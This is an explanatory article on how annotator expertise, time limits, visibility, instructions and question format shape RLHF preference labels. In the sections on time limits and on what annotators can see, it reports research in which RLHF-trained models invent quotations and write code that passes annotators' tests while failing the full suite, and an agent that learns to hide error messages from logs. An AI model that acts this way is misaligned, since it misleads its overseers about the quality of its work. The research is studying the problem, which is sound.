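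This failure occurs because reversing the sign of every score and every $\beta$ leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, so the labels fit "most annotators are right" and "most annotators are wrong" equally well. The method starts by treating all annotators as equally reliable, so it favors the majority's answers. In the 80/20 example, where the correct answer wins only 47% of comparisons, it would start by favoring the wrong answer and could end up reversing the experts' votes. The developer could use a few test questions with known answers to determine which side to trust.

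Real novices are also unlikely to be wrong about everything. Someone who misjudges drug doses may be a good judge of tone, and a single number per person can't represent that difference. When Hosseini and colleagues simulated an annotator who was wrong only some of the time, training gave that annotator's choices little weight instead of reversing them.

Labels with only two options make expertise even harder to estimate. *REALM* (2026) presents a method for estimating annotators' expertise without an answer key. The method ranked simulated annotators correctly in all fifteen tests. But on PIQA, where each question has two choices, it estimated the most reliable annotator's expertise at 0.28 when the true value was 0.9. On datasets with more options, its estimates for the most reliable annotators were between 0.81 and 0.99.

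### Choosing whom to ask

A developer can send each comparison to someone qualified to judge it, rather than correct for unreliable labels afterwards. To test how much this could help, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, simulated four annotators, each with a high $\beta$ in one region of a task and a lower one elsewhere. They used the annotators' labels to train AI agents on two standard control problems.

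When the researchers assigned comparisons at random, an agent learning to balance a pole on a cart averaged a score of 396 over five runs. When they always asked the annotator with the highest $\beta$ for that comparison, it averaged 756. For an agent learning to walk, the average rose from 259 to 890. The walking result is clear, but the balancing scores varied so much between runs (standard deviations of 338 and 334) that the size of that gain is uncertain after five runs.

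Some comparisons had no suitable judge, because the two behaviours fell in different annotators' specialities. Choosing pairs of similar behaviours avoided this and raised the walking score further, to 950. On the pole task it lowered the score to 580, possibly because the reward model learned little from similar pairs. The researchers gave the system each annotator's true $\beta$, so these scores show what a perfect assignment could achieve. They acknowledge that no one has this information about real people.

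Freedman and colleagues propose a method called active teacher selection ("teacher" is their word for an annotator), which also considers what each annotator costs. At each step, the system either acts on its current estimates or pays to ask a particular annotator for a comparison. It plans several steps ahead and asks only when the answer is likely to improve its later choices.

The test case is a system that recommends conferences to a student, based on the kinds of papers presented there. It can consult three professors. One answers at random, one is barely better than random ($\beta = 0.01$), and one is almost never wrong ($\beta = 50$). Across 20 versions of the problem, the system earned the most reward when it could choose which professor to ask. If it could decide only when to ask, and the professor was picked at random, it typically failed to identify the best conference.

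A less accurate annotator can be more informative. In the example, papers on applications have a relevance of 8, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1, and the best conference is the one with mostly application papers. If application papers had a relevance of 6 instead, a conference with mostly benchmark papers would be slightly better. The near-perfect professor prefers applications to benchmarks in both cases, so the system can't learn from those answers which conference to recommend. An annotator with $\beta = 0.5$ would prefer applications 82% of the time in the first case and 62% in the second. Over many questions, the system could infer the size of the difference from how often the annotator made errors, provided it knew the annotator's $\beta$.

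Data from real experts strongly contradict the assumption in both studies that annotators share one set of preferences and differ only in how accurately they report them.

### Experts and crowdworkers on the same pairs

Zhang and colleagues studied disagreement using MultiPref, a dataset with four judgements for each of its 10,461 pairs, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), which uses the dataset to train reward models, 227 people took part. Zhang and colleagues reported an overall agreement between annotators of only 0.268 on a weighted version of Cohen's kappa.

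Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts who judged a pair disagreed 50.1% of the time. Some of these disagreements are mild, because one expert may have called a tie where the other had a preference. Even so, if expertise simply meant a high $\beta$ and a shared idea of the better answer, two experts should agree on most pairs that aren't close.

Jha compared the two groups on the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The experts' verdict differed from the crowdworkers' on 23.6% of these pairs, including 9.2% where the groups chose opposite winners. Jha considers 9.2% a minimum because these are the easier pairs. But the estimate for the whole dataset ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on how one counts disagreements within a group.

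The label can depend on whether a developer hires experts or crowdworkers, and also on which two experts happen to see a pair. MultiPref can't show who was right, because it has no answer key. The experts may have caught errors that the crowdworkers missed, or cared about different qualities in an answer.

These differences can disappear when labels are averaged. Jha used each group's labels to rank the six AI models that had written the answers, and the two rankings were identical. The match was partly luck. When Jha resampled the data, at least one model changed places in 28% of the samples, and with ten models the estimated chance of a change was 86%. Jha expects reward-model training to depend more on who the annotators are, because it uses the individual labels, but did not train a reward model to test this.

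*RE-PO* (2025) offers some evidence that knowing who gave each label can improve training. Its method estimates a reliability for each of MultiPref's 227 annotators and gives more weight to labels that are probably correct. Compared with ordinary DPO, it raised a small Llama 3 model's score on AlpacaEval 2 from 36.7 to 41.1 and a Mistral model's from 28.8 to 31.8. AlpacaEval 2 uses an AI judge to compare answers, and the gains persisted with a different AI judge.

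The method has no outside source of truth, so an annotator whose choices are unusual but correct can look unreliable. These results therefore don't show that it found the real experts. Using AI judges adds to the uncertainty. Jha tested three other AI judges on MultiPref, and all three agreed more often with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points.

### Rating outside one's field

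Annotators often know when a question is beyond them, and a project can use that knowledge by letting them skip the question. In December 2024, TechCrunch reported that Google had withdrawn this option from contractors who rated its Gemini models' answers through the outsourcing company GlobalLogic.

Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* quotes an earlier guideline that told contractors rating Gemini's answers to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. The new guideline read: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Contractors were to rate the parts they understood and note that they did not know the field. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing or if it contained harmful material that required a special consent form. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini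 terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a specialized cardiology question, which a contractor with no scientific background could previously have skipped. One contractor objected that skipping had been meant to pass the task to someone better qualified.

Google replied that raters also assess style, format and other qualities. It said their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, taken together, help to measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson told Engadget that the change would not necessarily make Gemini less accurate, because raters were supposed to judge only what they understood.

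If that reply is complete, the case is more about evaluation than training, although companies also use evaluations to decide which version of a model to keep. Google is right that someone who knows no cardiology can usefully judge the layout of an answer about it. But that person's overall rating carries much more information about layout than about medicine, as in the earlier example where annotators judged layout reliably and correctness poorly. The note would let Google separate such ratings from a cardiologist's, but only if someone loaded the column it was stored in, which nobody did for the nurse's comment.

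### Three minutes or ten

Raters at GlobalLogic have also complained about deadlines. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), a blog post, quotes a September 2025 Guardian report in which one rater said her time per task fell from 30 minutes to 15. She had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each, sometimes more. Ten of Google's raters told the Guardian they had become disillusioned, partly because of tighter deadlines. These accounts don't measure the effect on the ratings.

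*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people under a time limit judged a model's answers before and after RLHF.

In the reading task, annotators saw a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, so at 250 words a minute an annotator could read about a fifth of a passage in that time. The researchers hired 45 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and kept the 35 who did well enough in a training phase.

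In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem. They could write their own tests and run the program. In both tasks, annotators earned more for correct decisions and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways. One used a reward model trained on people's judgements of arguments in the same kind of task, and the other used a reward model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two AI models. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they simulated one by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests available. They based this on a pilot study in which annotators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The simulated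 reward correlated with human verdicts almost as well as one person's verdicts did with another's (0.59 compared with 0.63).

In the results, approval is the share of outputs that annotators judged correct. A false positive is a wrong output that they judged correct. The researchers counted false positives only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Annotators' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
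|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. Before RLHF, annotators recognized 59% of the wrong answers as wrong. After RLHF with the task-specific reward, they recognized only about 35%, the same accuracy as the novices in the invented example.

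The annotators' comments help explain how this happened. The trained reading model invented quotations and statistics that looked more convincing than the original model's, and it defended wrong answers more consistently. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow and made fewer of the obvious mistakes that people look for first. One of its programs passed every test the annotator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem failed the annotator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

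Annotators tried at least as hard after the models were trained. They used the full three minutes in both conditions, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained models (558 seconds compared with 540). The flawed rewards seem to be why annotators were misled, because models trained on true correctness misled them much less often.

The study doesn't isolate the effect of the time limit. The judgements behind the task-specific reward model came from an earlier project whose annotators had no time limit and were told to do their best. With that reward model, false positives still rose by 24.1 percentage points, compared with 23.5 for the Chatbot Arena version. The reward in the programming task used no human judgements. Every annotator in the final evaluation worked under their task's time limit, so the results can't show whether more time would have helped.

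The study is therefore strong evidence that training against incomplete checks can make errors harder to spot, but weak evidence about how many of those errors come from haste. A direct test would have the same annotators judge the same answers twice, once with three minutes and once with thirty, then train a model on each set of labels. Logs of how long annotators chose to spend are a poor substitute, because people also answer quickly when the choice is easy.

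### What the annotator can see

More time doesn't help annotators who can't access the relevant facts. When a chatbot searches the web, for example, users can press thumbs up without seeing the pages it read. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses what RLHF teaches a model when people see only part of what it did.

Let $G(s)$ be the true value of a sequence of events $s$. The annotator sees only an observation $o(s)$, such as a log file, and has a belief $B(s' \mid o)$ about how likely each possible sequence $s'$ is, given that observation. The annotator then compares not the true values but the expected values according to this belief:

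$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s' \mid o(s)\big)\,G(s').$$

Standard RLHF treats the labels as judgements of $G$, so it trains the model to maximize $G_{\text{obs}}$, which measures how good the events look.

One of their examples is an agent that installs software and can add a command that hides error messages from the log, which is all the annotator sees. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the installation fails half the time. Success is worth 6, a failure with a visible error is worth −4, a hidden failure is worth −5 because the user can't easily fix it, and not trying is worth 0. If the log contains no message about the installation, the annotator thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid an error and a 90% chance that it never tried. The annotator therefore values a hidden failure at $0.1 \times (-5) = -0.5$, compared with −4 for a visible one.

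| Strategy | True average value | Average value to the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Leave errors visible | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Hide errors | 0.5 | 2.75 |

RLHF would teach the agent to hide errors unless the annotator thought an empty log meant a hidden failure at least 80% of the time. Recruiting more consistent annotators wouldn't help, because someone with a very high $\beta$ and an estimate below 80% would make the same mistake more reliably.

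Lang and colleagues prove that a model can go wrong in this setting in only two ways, at least one of which must occur. Let $J$ be a policy's true average value and $J_{\text{obs}}$ its average value as the annotator sees it. Let $E^+$ be the average amount by which the annotator overestimates what happened, and $E^-$ the average amount by which they underestimate it. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^+ - E^-.$$

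Suppose RLHF produces a policy that looks better to the annotator than the best policy but is actually worse. Its apparent return $J_{\text{obs}}$ is higher than the best policy's and its true return $J$ is lower, so the annotator's average overestimation minus average underestimation, $E^+ - E^-$, must be higher. The annotator must therefore overestimate more, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or underestimate less, which they call overjustification. The proof requires that the same events always produce the same observation, but it doesn't require the model to intend to deceive.

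Overjustification can make an agent's output worse for the user even though it leaves the annotator better informed. In a second example, a successful installation normally produces no message, and the annotator suspects that silence means the agent did nothing, so the agent learns to print a long log that the user doesn't want. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that they did last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

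The theorem shows what training rewards, but not how large the effect is in practice. It also depends on the annotator's belief staying fixed. An ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the policy behaved would make no error on average, so annotators who learn how the policy misleads them could remove some of the incentive. But in the experiment where programs passed annotators' tests and failed the full set, the annotators could read all the code, so something like deceptive inflation can happen with real people.

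If the developer knew what the annotator saw and believed, training could take it into account. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where standard RLHF had failed, and they got the best policy in three. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the labels did not contain enough information to determine the right policy. In the first installation example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was hiding errors, so even with infinitely many labels the developer could learn only an average of the two values.

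Developers also can't realistically know exactly what an annotator believes about every possible course of events. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes describing a belief as a list of features that the annotator thinks the AI's behaviour has, and studies when a less exact description is enough. This work is still theoretical. A simpler option is to pay some annotators to inspect everything and use their judgements alongside cheaper ones based on the log.

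### What the annotator believes about the agent

Even annotators who see everything that happened may judge it by what they expect the agent to do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The short road is better for a perfect driver and worse for a clumsy one. An annotator who prefers a video of the car taking the cliff road may be assuming that it will always drive that well.

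In Dandekar and colleagues' preference model, annotators compare actions by how well things would turn out if the agent continued with the skill they believe it has. The most useful belief is therefore one that leads to the best policy the agent can learn from the available comparisons, which is not always the belief that the agent will become perfect. In a simplified setting with noiseless labels, they prove that if the annotator misjudges the value of one action by $\delta$, the trained policy loses at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ in value, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the limit is ten times the original error.

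One experiment tested the idea on a simulated agent that had to cross a grid to a goal without falling off a cliff. When the agent had perfect control, labels made assuming perfect control led to an average return of 7.92, while labels made assuming very noisy control (a noise level of 0.5) led to 3.47. When the agent's control was that noisy, the labels made assuming noisy control did better, with −7.36 compared with −8.45. But at a noise level of 0.1, labels made assuming perfect control led to a higher return than labels based on the true noise level (3.11 compared with 1.47).

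The researchers then tested whether such beliefs affect real people. Before judging pairs of driving videos, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no introductory video. Each of the 15 pairs showed one faster and one more cautious drive, both legal. After attention checks and balancing, 46 people remained in each group.

People who had seen the crash were more likely to prefer the cautious drive than people who had seen the good driving ($p = 0.015$). The effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). In random pairs with one person from each group, the person who had seen the crash would lean further towards caution 31 percentage points more often than the other person would. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence,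 so the effect across all the labels could be different.

The study shows that a short video can change the labels even when annotators compare the same clips. The researchers did not train a policy on these answers, so the study doesn't show how much this would change a trained car's driving. But a preference for caution that came from watching a crash may no longer be appropriate once the car has improved, and nobody could tell this from the label alone. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling annotators about the agent's known limits and showing them its latest behaviour as training proceeds.

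The written instructions may also have contributed to the result. They told participants that the survey was meant to improve a self-driving car. The researchers chose this wording so that people would think about what the car might do next instead of simply grading the clips.

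## What question was the annotator answering?

Instructions can also change which answer counts as better. A developer may tell annotators what standard to use when comparing two answers, let them choose their own, or even ask them to pick the worse answer. The training file has the same three fields in every case.

### Two pipelines from 2022

OpenAI told InstructGPT's annotators to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labelled training data. In the final evaluations, annotators were told to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about" (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The researchers kept helpfulness first in training because the alternative required hard decisions about when the model should refuse a request. Acceptable risk differs between applications,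 and a model that learned to refuse might also refuse innocent requests.

In the evaluations, annotators could still favour a much more helpful answer if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless, but not in high-stakes fields such as medicine. An annotator who noticed the danger in the fixed paracetamol dose would therefore have to choose answer A. When labelling training data, the same annotator could choose B, which gives the parent a dose straight away. Both choices would follow the instructions but produce opposite labels.

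InstructGPT's behaviour fits the training priorities. It usually did what users asked even when that could cause harm, and when users asked for toxic text it wrote much more toxic text than GPT-3, the model OpenAI had started from. OpenAI did not train a second model on labels with the opposite priorities, so nobody can tell how much of this behaviour came from the instructions. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT hedged on easy questions partly because they had instructed annotators to reward answers that admit uncertainty. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict the result accurately.

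OpenAI also rewrote the instructions during the InstructGPT project, when they were confusing or when the researchers changed their minds about what to measure. Someone who knows only that a label came from this project therefore cannot tell which version of the instructions the annotator had read.

Anthropic left much more of the interpretation to its annotators. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. They hoped that a large and varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller, more closely checked one. They told workers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, and workers often preferred answers with broken web links.

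Anthropic told workers which answer to pick in each of two tasks. When asking the model for help, they picked the more helpful answer. When trying to provoke bad behaviour, they picked the more harmful one. A click therefore meant "better" in the first task and "worse" in the second. A developer who lost track of which task a click came from would train the model to prefer harmful answers. The two sets of labels conflict even when the clicks are interpreted correctly. Reward models trained mainly for one quality did much worse than chance on the other.

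The companies also chose their annotators differently. OpenAI tested applicants on how often they agreed with its researchers, with a flexible cutoff of 75%, and then answered annotators' questions in a shared chat room. Anthropic judged workers on how well they wrote and how varied their conversations were. It later found that its researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons, while OpenAI's annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Anthropic's figure compares researchers with workers, OpenAI's compares workers with each other, and the prompts were different, so the gap can't be credited to OpenAI's detailed instructions. Screening doesn't clearly explain it either, because a second group of OpenAI annotators, whom the company had not screened, agreed with each other 77% of the time.

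### Assistant, witness or legislator

The philosopher Steve Coyne argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) that annotators can play three roles, which developers rarely state and often mix up. Annotators may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to review. They may give evidence about something the designers don't know, such as whether a dose is safe or whether a community finds a joke offensive. Or they may have the authority to decide on behalf of the people the system affects.

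The nurse's preference for answer A means something different in each role. If her role is to extend the designers' judgement, and their guideline favours answers that a user can act on at once, her choice may be a mistake that they are free to overrule. If she is giving evidence about a medical fact, her profession makes her choice count for more than the choices of three people without medical training. If she holds authority, her profession gives her choice no extra weight, and its weight depends on whether the developer selected her in a way that lets her represent other people.

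| Role | What the annotator contributes | What the developer needs to know about the annotator | What disagreement means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | The designers' judgement, applied to new cases | Instructions followed; agreement with the designers | Error |
| Evidence about facts | Knowledge that the designers lack | Relevant expertise | Usually error |
| Evidence about a community's views | A sample of opinion, or good knowledge of it | Whether the pool represents the community | Part of the finding |
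| Authority | A decision on behalf of those affected | How the developer selected the pool, and whom it represents | A conflict to settle by a fair rule |

The annotators' role also determines how a developer should combine their judgements. Suppose six out of ten say that a joke is inoffensive. If the annotators stand in for the designers, the label is "inoffensive" and the other four were wrong. If they are a sample of the community, the finding is that 40% took offence, and a majority label discards that information. If they hold authority, the six may win the vote, but the developer has to justify majority rule, particularly if the same group keeps losing.

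Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension and Anthropic's 2022 project as evidence. InstructGPT counts as extension because Ouyang and colleagues write that they are aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers. Neither project is a pure case. OpenAI also asked applicants which cultural groups' sensitive speech they felt able to identify, which makes more sense if annotators are supposed to know things that the designers don't. Coyne's example of mixing at Anthropic is weaker. Coyne says staff used a Slack channel to discuss hard cases with workers, which diluted the workers' independent judgement, but Bai and colleagues describe the channel as a way to make sure that pay was fair and to hear about problems.

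Vague instructions can also leave annotators on the same project playing different roles. In its evaluation instructions, OpenAI asked annotators to ensure that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, but didn't specify whose idea of harm to use. One annotator might apply what they take to be company policy, another their own conscience, and a third a guess about public opinion. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain why annotators so often disagree. Clearer wording might help. An annotator asked "Which best fits company policy?" would be extending the company's judgment, while one asked "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" would be giving evidence about other people's views.

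Coyne mainly recommends collecting judgements of different qualities separately, each from people suited to it. People with the relevant knowledge would judge whether a medication dose is correct, and the company would decide whether the model should sound excited or neutral. When the nurse chose between a careful, sober answer and a warm, risky one, she answered both questions with a single click. Collecting separate judgements costs more, and someone still has to decide how much each quality should count.

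This is a philosophical argument, and Coyne calls for experiments on how instructions affect the way annotators approach their task. If annotators gave the same answers in every role, the roles would still matter for who is responsible for the result, but they wouldn't change the data. No experiment described here has assigned annotators to Coyne's roles, but two have tested the narrower question of whether people answer differently when only the form of the question changes.

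### The same items in a different format

Survey researchers have known for decades that small changes in a question can shift the answers. Asking whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television gets different results from asking whether it should "allow" them. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) tested whether such effects carry through to trained models.

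The 917 annotators, all in the United States, judged whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. They all read the same definitions and examples, but each was randomly assigned one of five screen layouts. Three people judged each of the 3,000 tweets in each layout.

| Layout | Judged offensive | Judged hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
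| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The single screen produced the lowest rates for both categories. Kern and colleagues suspect it is the most common layout in practice because it needs the fewest clicks. Annotators may have ticked one box and moved on when both applied. Seeing the categories together may also have made them think harder about the difference. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

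The researchers then fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, on the labels from each layout, repeating the training ten times with different random starting points. When they tested the models on labels from all five layouts combined, the models' accuracy differed only slightly. For offensive language, balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on offensive and inoffensive tweets, ranged from 77.2% for the single-screen model to 80.2%. For hate speech, it ranged from 68.1% to 70.4%.

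The models' individual predictions differed more. For offensive language, the four models trained on the other layouts agreed with each other at 0.86 to 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), while the single-screen model agreed with them at only 0.68 to 0.75. This is good evidence that the layout affected what the model learned. For hate speech, every pair of models agreed at 0.75 to 0.84, and no layout stood out. Kern and colleagues don't report how well two models trained on labels from the same layout agree, so some of that disagreement may come from the particular people who judged each tweet or from chance in training.

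The models did not do best on test labels collected in the same layout as their training labels, which is evidence against the idea that each layout teaches its own standard. The layout of the test data often affected the scores more than the layout of the training data. Recording the layout could therefore help a developer interpret a test score, but this experiment gives little reason to expect that matching the layouts would improve the model.

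Judging chatbot answers differs from giving tweets yes-or-no labels. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, used 720 items from Anthropic's 2022 data, half from the helpfulness task and half from the harmlessness task. Their 33 annotators, recruited through a graduate computer science course, judged each item in two formats at different times. In one, they rated single answers from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both answers together and chose the better one, or neither. They were asked to judge "quality", which the instructions deliberately left undefined.

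The researchers inferred each person's preference from the difference between their two ratings and compared it with the same person's direct choice. The two matched 60% of the time. In another 28% of cases, the person had a preference in one format and none in the other, which can easily happen when someone rates both answers 4. In the remaining 12%, the person rated one answer higher but chose the other.

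For comparison, two different people judging the same pair directly gave the same verdict 59% of the time. By this strict measure, annotators agreed with themselves across formats about as often as they agreed with someone else using the same format. Which items were hard also depended on the format. The sets of items on which annotators were far apart in each format had an overlap of only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

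Part of this inconsistency probably arises because people change their minds between sessions. The study didn't ask anyone to repeat the same format, so it can't show how much. But it does weaken a common reason for preferring comparisons, their supposedly greater reliability, because annotators agreed with each other about as much on single ratings.

Losing the annotator's question also complicates comparisons between datasets. HelpSteer2 annotators scored each answer separately, and Zhang and colleagues derived preferences by subtracting one score from the other. MultiPref annotators compared the answers directly. After conversion, both datasets record a preferred answer and a rejected one, and those fields don't show that the annotators did different tasks.

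### Disagreement with a cause

Zhang and colleagues looked for the reasons behind such disagreements. They counted a pair as divergent if annotators preferred different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. By that definition, annotators diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

The researchers read 100 divergent pairs from each dataset and identified ten causes of disagreement in four groups: an underspecified task, the style of the response, refusals, and errors. Three of them then independently labelled the causes in 50 new pairs from each dataset, allowing several per pair. They agreed moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.59.

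Length was the most common cause of disagreement, contributing to 38% of divergent pairs in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. For example, one user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long. Formatting mattered in 20% and 32% of pairs, and errors, such as invented facts, in only 14% and 24%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences and isn't just noise.

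An underspecified task played a part in 20% of divergent pairs in MultiPref and 22% in HelpSteer2. One prompt told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database program. One answer described, in the first person, how robust and scalable it was, while the other imitated the blank command line that a real server would show. Both are sensible readings of the request, so two annotators who chose differently may have had the same taste in answers but interpreted the task differently.

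If two people read the request differently, a clearer prompt or a clarifying question could resolve their disagreement. If they read it the same way but one likes short answers, clarifying the task won't help, although a fact about the user might. Standard reward models handle neither case well. Zhang and colleagues found that these models favoured one answer about as decisively on pairs where annotators disagreed as on pairs where they agreed.

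The researchers inferred these causes from reading the answers, and nobody asked the annotators why they chose what they did. A large difference in length is easy to see whether or not it caused the disagreement. The percentages would be stronger evidence alongside the same figures for pairs on which annotators agreed, because those answers differ in length too.

### Answers without a preference

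People can also disagree when they have no real preference to report. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many respondents who answered the same political question months apart gave close to random answers, seemingly because they had no opinion but answered anyway. Later work by psychologists such as Paul Slovic suggested that people often form a preference only when asked for one, based on whatever features stand out. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that both problems occur in RLHF, especially when the question is about values, and that developers should test for them before deciding how to combine the labels.

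They divide annotators' responses into four types. To illustrate these types, they searched PRISM, a dataset in which people rate chatbot replies out of 100. They looked for cases where the same person had given the same reply, to the same prompt and from the same model, scores at least 15 points apart. They found 44, with an average gap of 35 points.

| Type | What lies behind the response | Example from PRISM | Cases | Suggested treatment |
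|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude, or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | A view formed on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question; interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion or careless reading | A reply that only repeated the user's message scored 91 and 50 | 4 | Fix the form, or screen annotators |
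| Genuine preference | A real view, possibly unsettled | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | 1 | Use for training |

The 25 non-attitudes are 57% of the cases, but this percentage doesn't show how common non-attitudes are overall, because the researchers selected only cases with large gaps. The classification also depends heavily on their own reasoning. They decided that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, so they classified all 18 inconsistent ratings of greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes.

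The repeated cases also weren't fully identical. The researchers matched the prompt, the reply and the model, but not the earlier conversation. One of their examples of a non-attitude is a reply to "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice", which one person scored 100 and then 50. If the advice had been good the first time and poor the second, both scores might make sense. A reasonable annotator could therefore look random when the earlier conversation is hidden.

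The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings from 0 to 100 of how harmful it would be to answer a prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts rated by the same people, and judged three pairs equivalent in meaning. Ratings of equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring its alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise a reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing its automatic shutdown.

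That is hard to defend as a considered view. The paper also reports a broader figure for this dataset, that 35.7% of ratings of similar prompts differed by at least 15 points. This is much weaker evidence because it includes the four pairs that the researchers judged to differ in harmfulness, so it counts some correct distinctions as inconsistencies.

### What a filter might remove

The filtering results mentioned earlier, in which 18.6% of majority verdicts on harm flipped and average ratings moved by 13.2 points, depend on how Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each annotator and theme

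$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme}}{\text{expected variance in random groups of the annotator's ratings}}.$$

A value near 1 means the annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts, while a value near 0 means the annotator rates everything in the theme alike.

However, some prompts within a theme are more dangerous than others. Suppose two annotators rate five prompts about drugs, ranging from a question about safe doses to a request for help with spiking a stranger's drink. The first gives 90, 95, 90, 95 and 90. The second gives 5, 20, 50, 80 and 95. If random groups of each person's ratings have a variance of 1,000, the first annotator's inconsistency is close to 0 and the second's is above 1. The filter would remove the second annotator, who can tell the prompts apart, and keep the first, who condemns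 the whole subject.

This could also explain the paper's finding that annotators with higher inconsistency gave lower harm ratings on average, with a correlation of −0.65. People who rate whole themes as harmful would have low inconsistency and high average ratings even if everyone's judgements were perfectly stable. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude instead that unstable judgements tend to be more permissive. The data don't rule out either explanation.

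In the detailed results, the 13.2 points are the gap between the average ratings of the more consistent and the less consistent half of the annotators. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

To reach each verdict, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators at random and took a majority vote on whether the prompt scored above 50. Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half flipped 11. The researchers don't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%. If the percentage combines them, 17 of the 28 flips came from filtering out the less consistent annotators. Some prompts near the threshold might also flip by chance when only five people vote.

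So there is fairly good evidence that some people give unstable answers, but only weak evidence that this filter would improve a dataset. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody has yet shown whether filtering or weighting by consistency produces a better reward model. They also point out that consistency checks can't catch an annotator who consistently answers the wrong question, for example by always taking "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the developer meant "informative".

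A filter based on exact repeats would avoid the problem with themes, but it could still remove people for the wrong reason. Suppose the nurse sees the paracetamol question twice. The first time, she pictures a toddler and chooses A. A month later she pictures a teenager, for whom the fixed dose is safe, and chooses B because it is quicker to use. She may have applied the same standard both times to a question that didn't give the child's age, but by the researchers' criteria she has a constructed preference at best.

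Whether to remove inconsistent annotators also depends on which of Coyne's roles they fill. Removing them is easy to justify if their job is to apply the designers' rules or to report facts. If they are there to represent the public, removing half of them changes whose views count, and in PluriHarms it would make the verdicts stricter.

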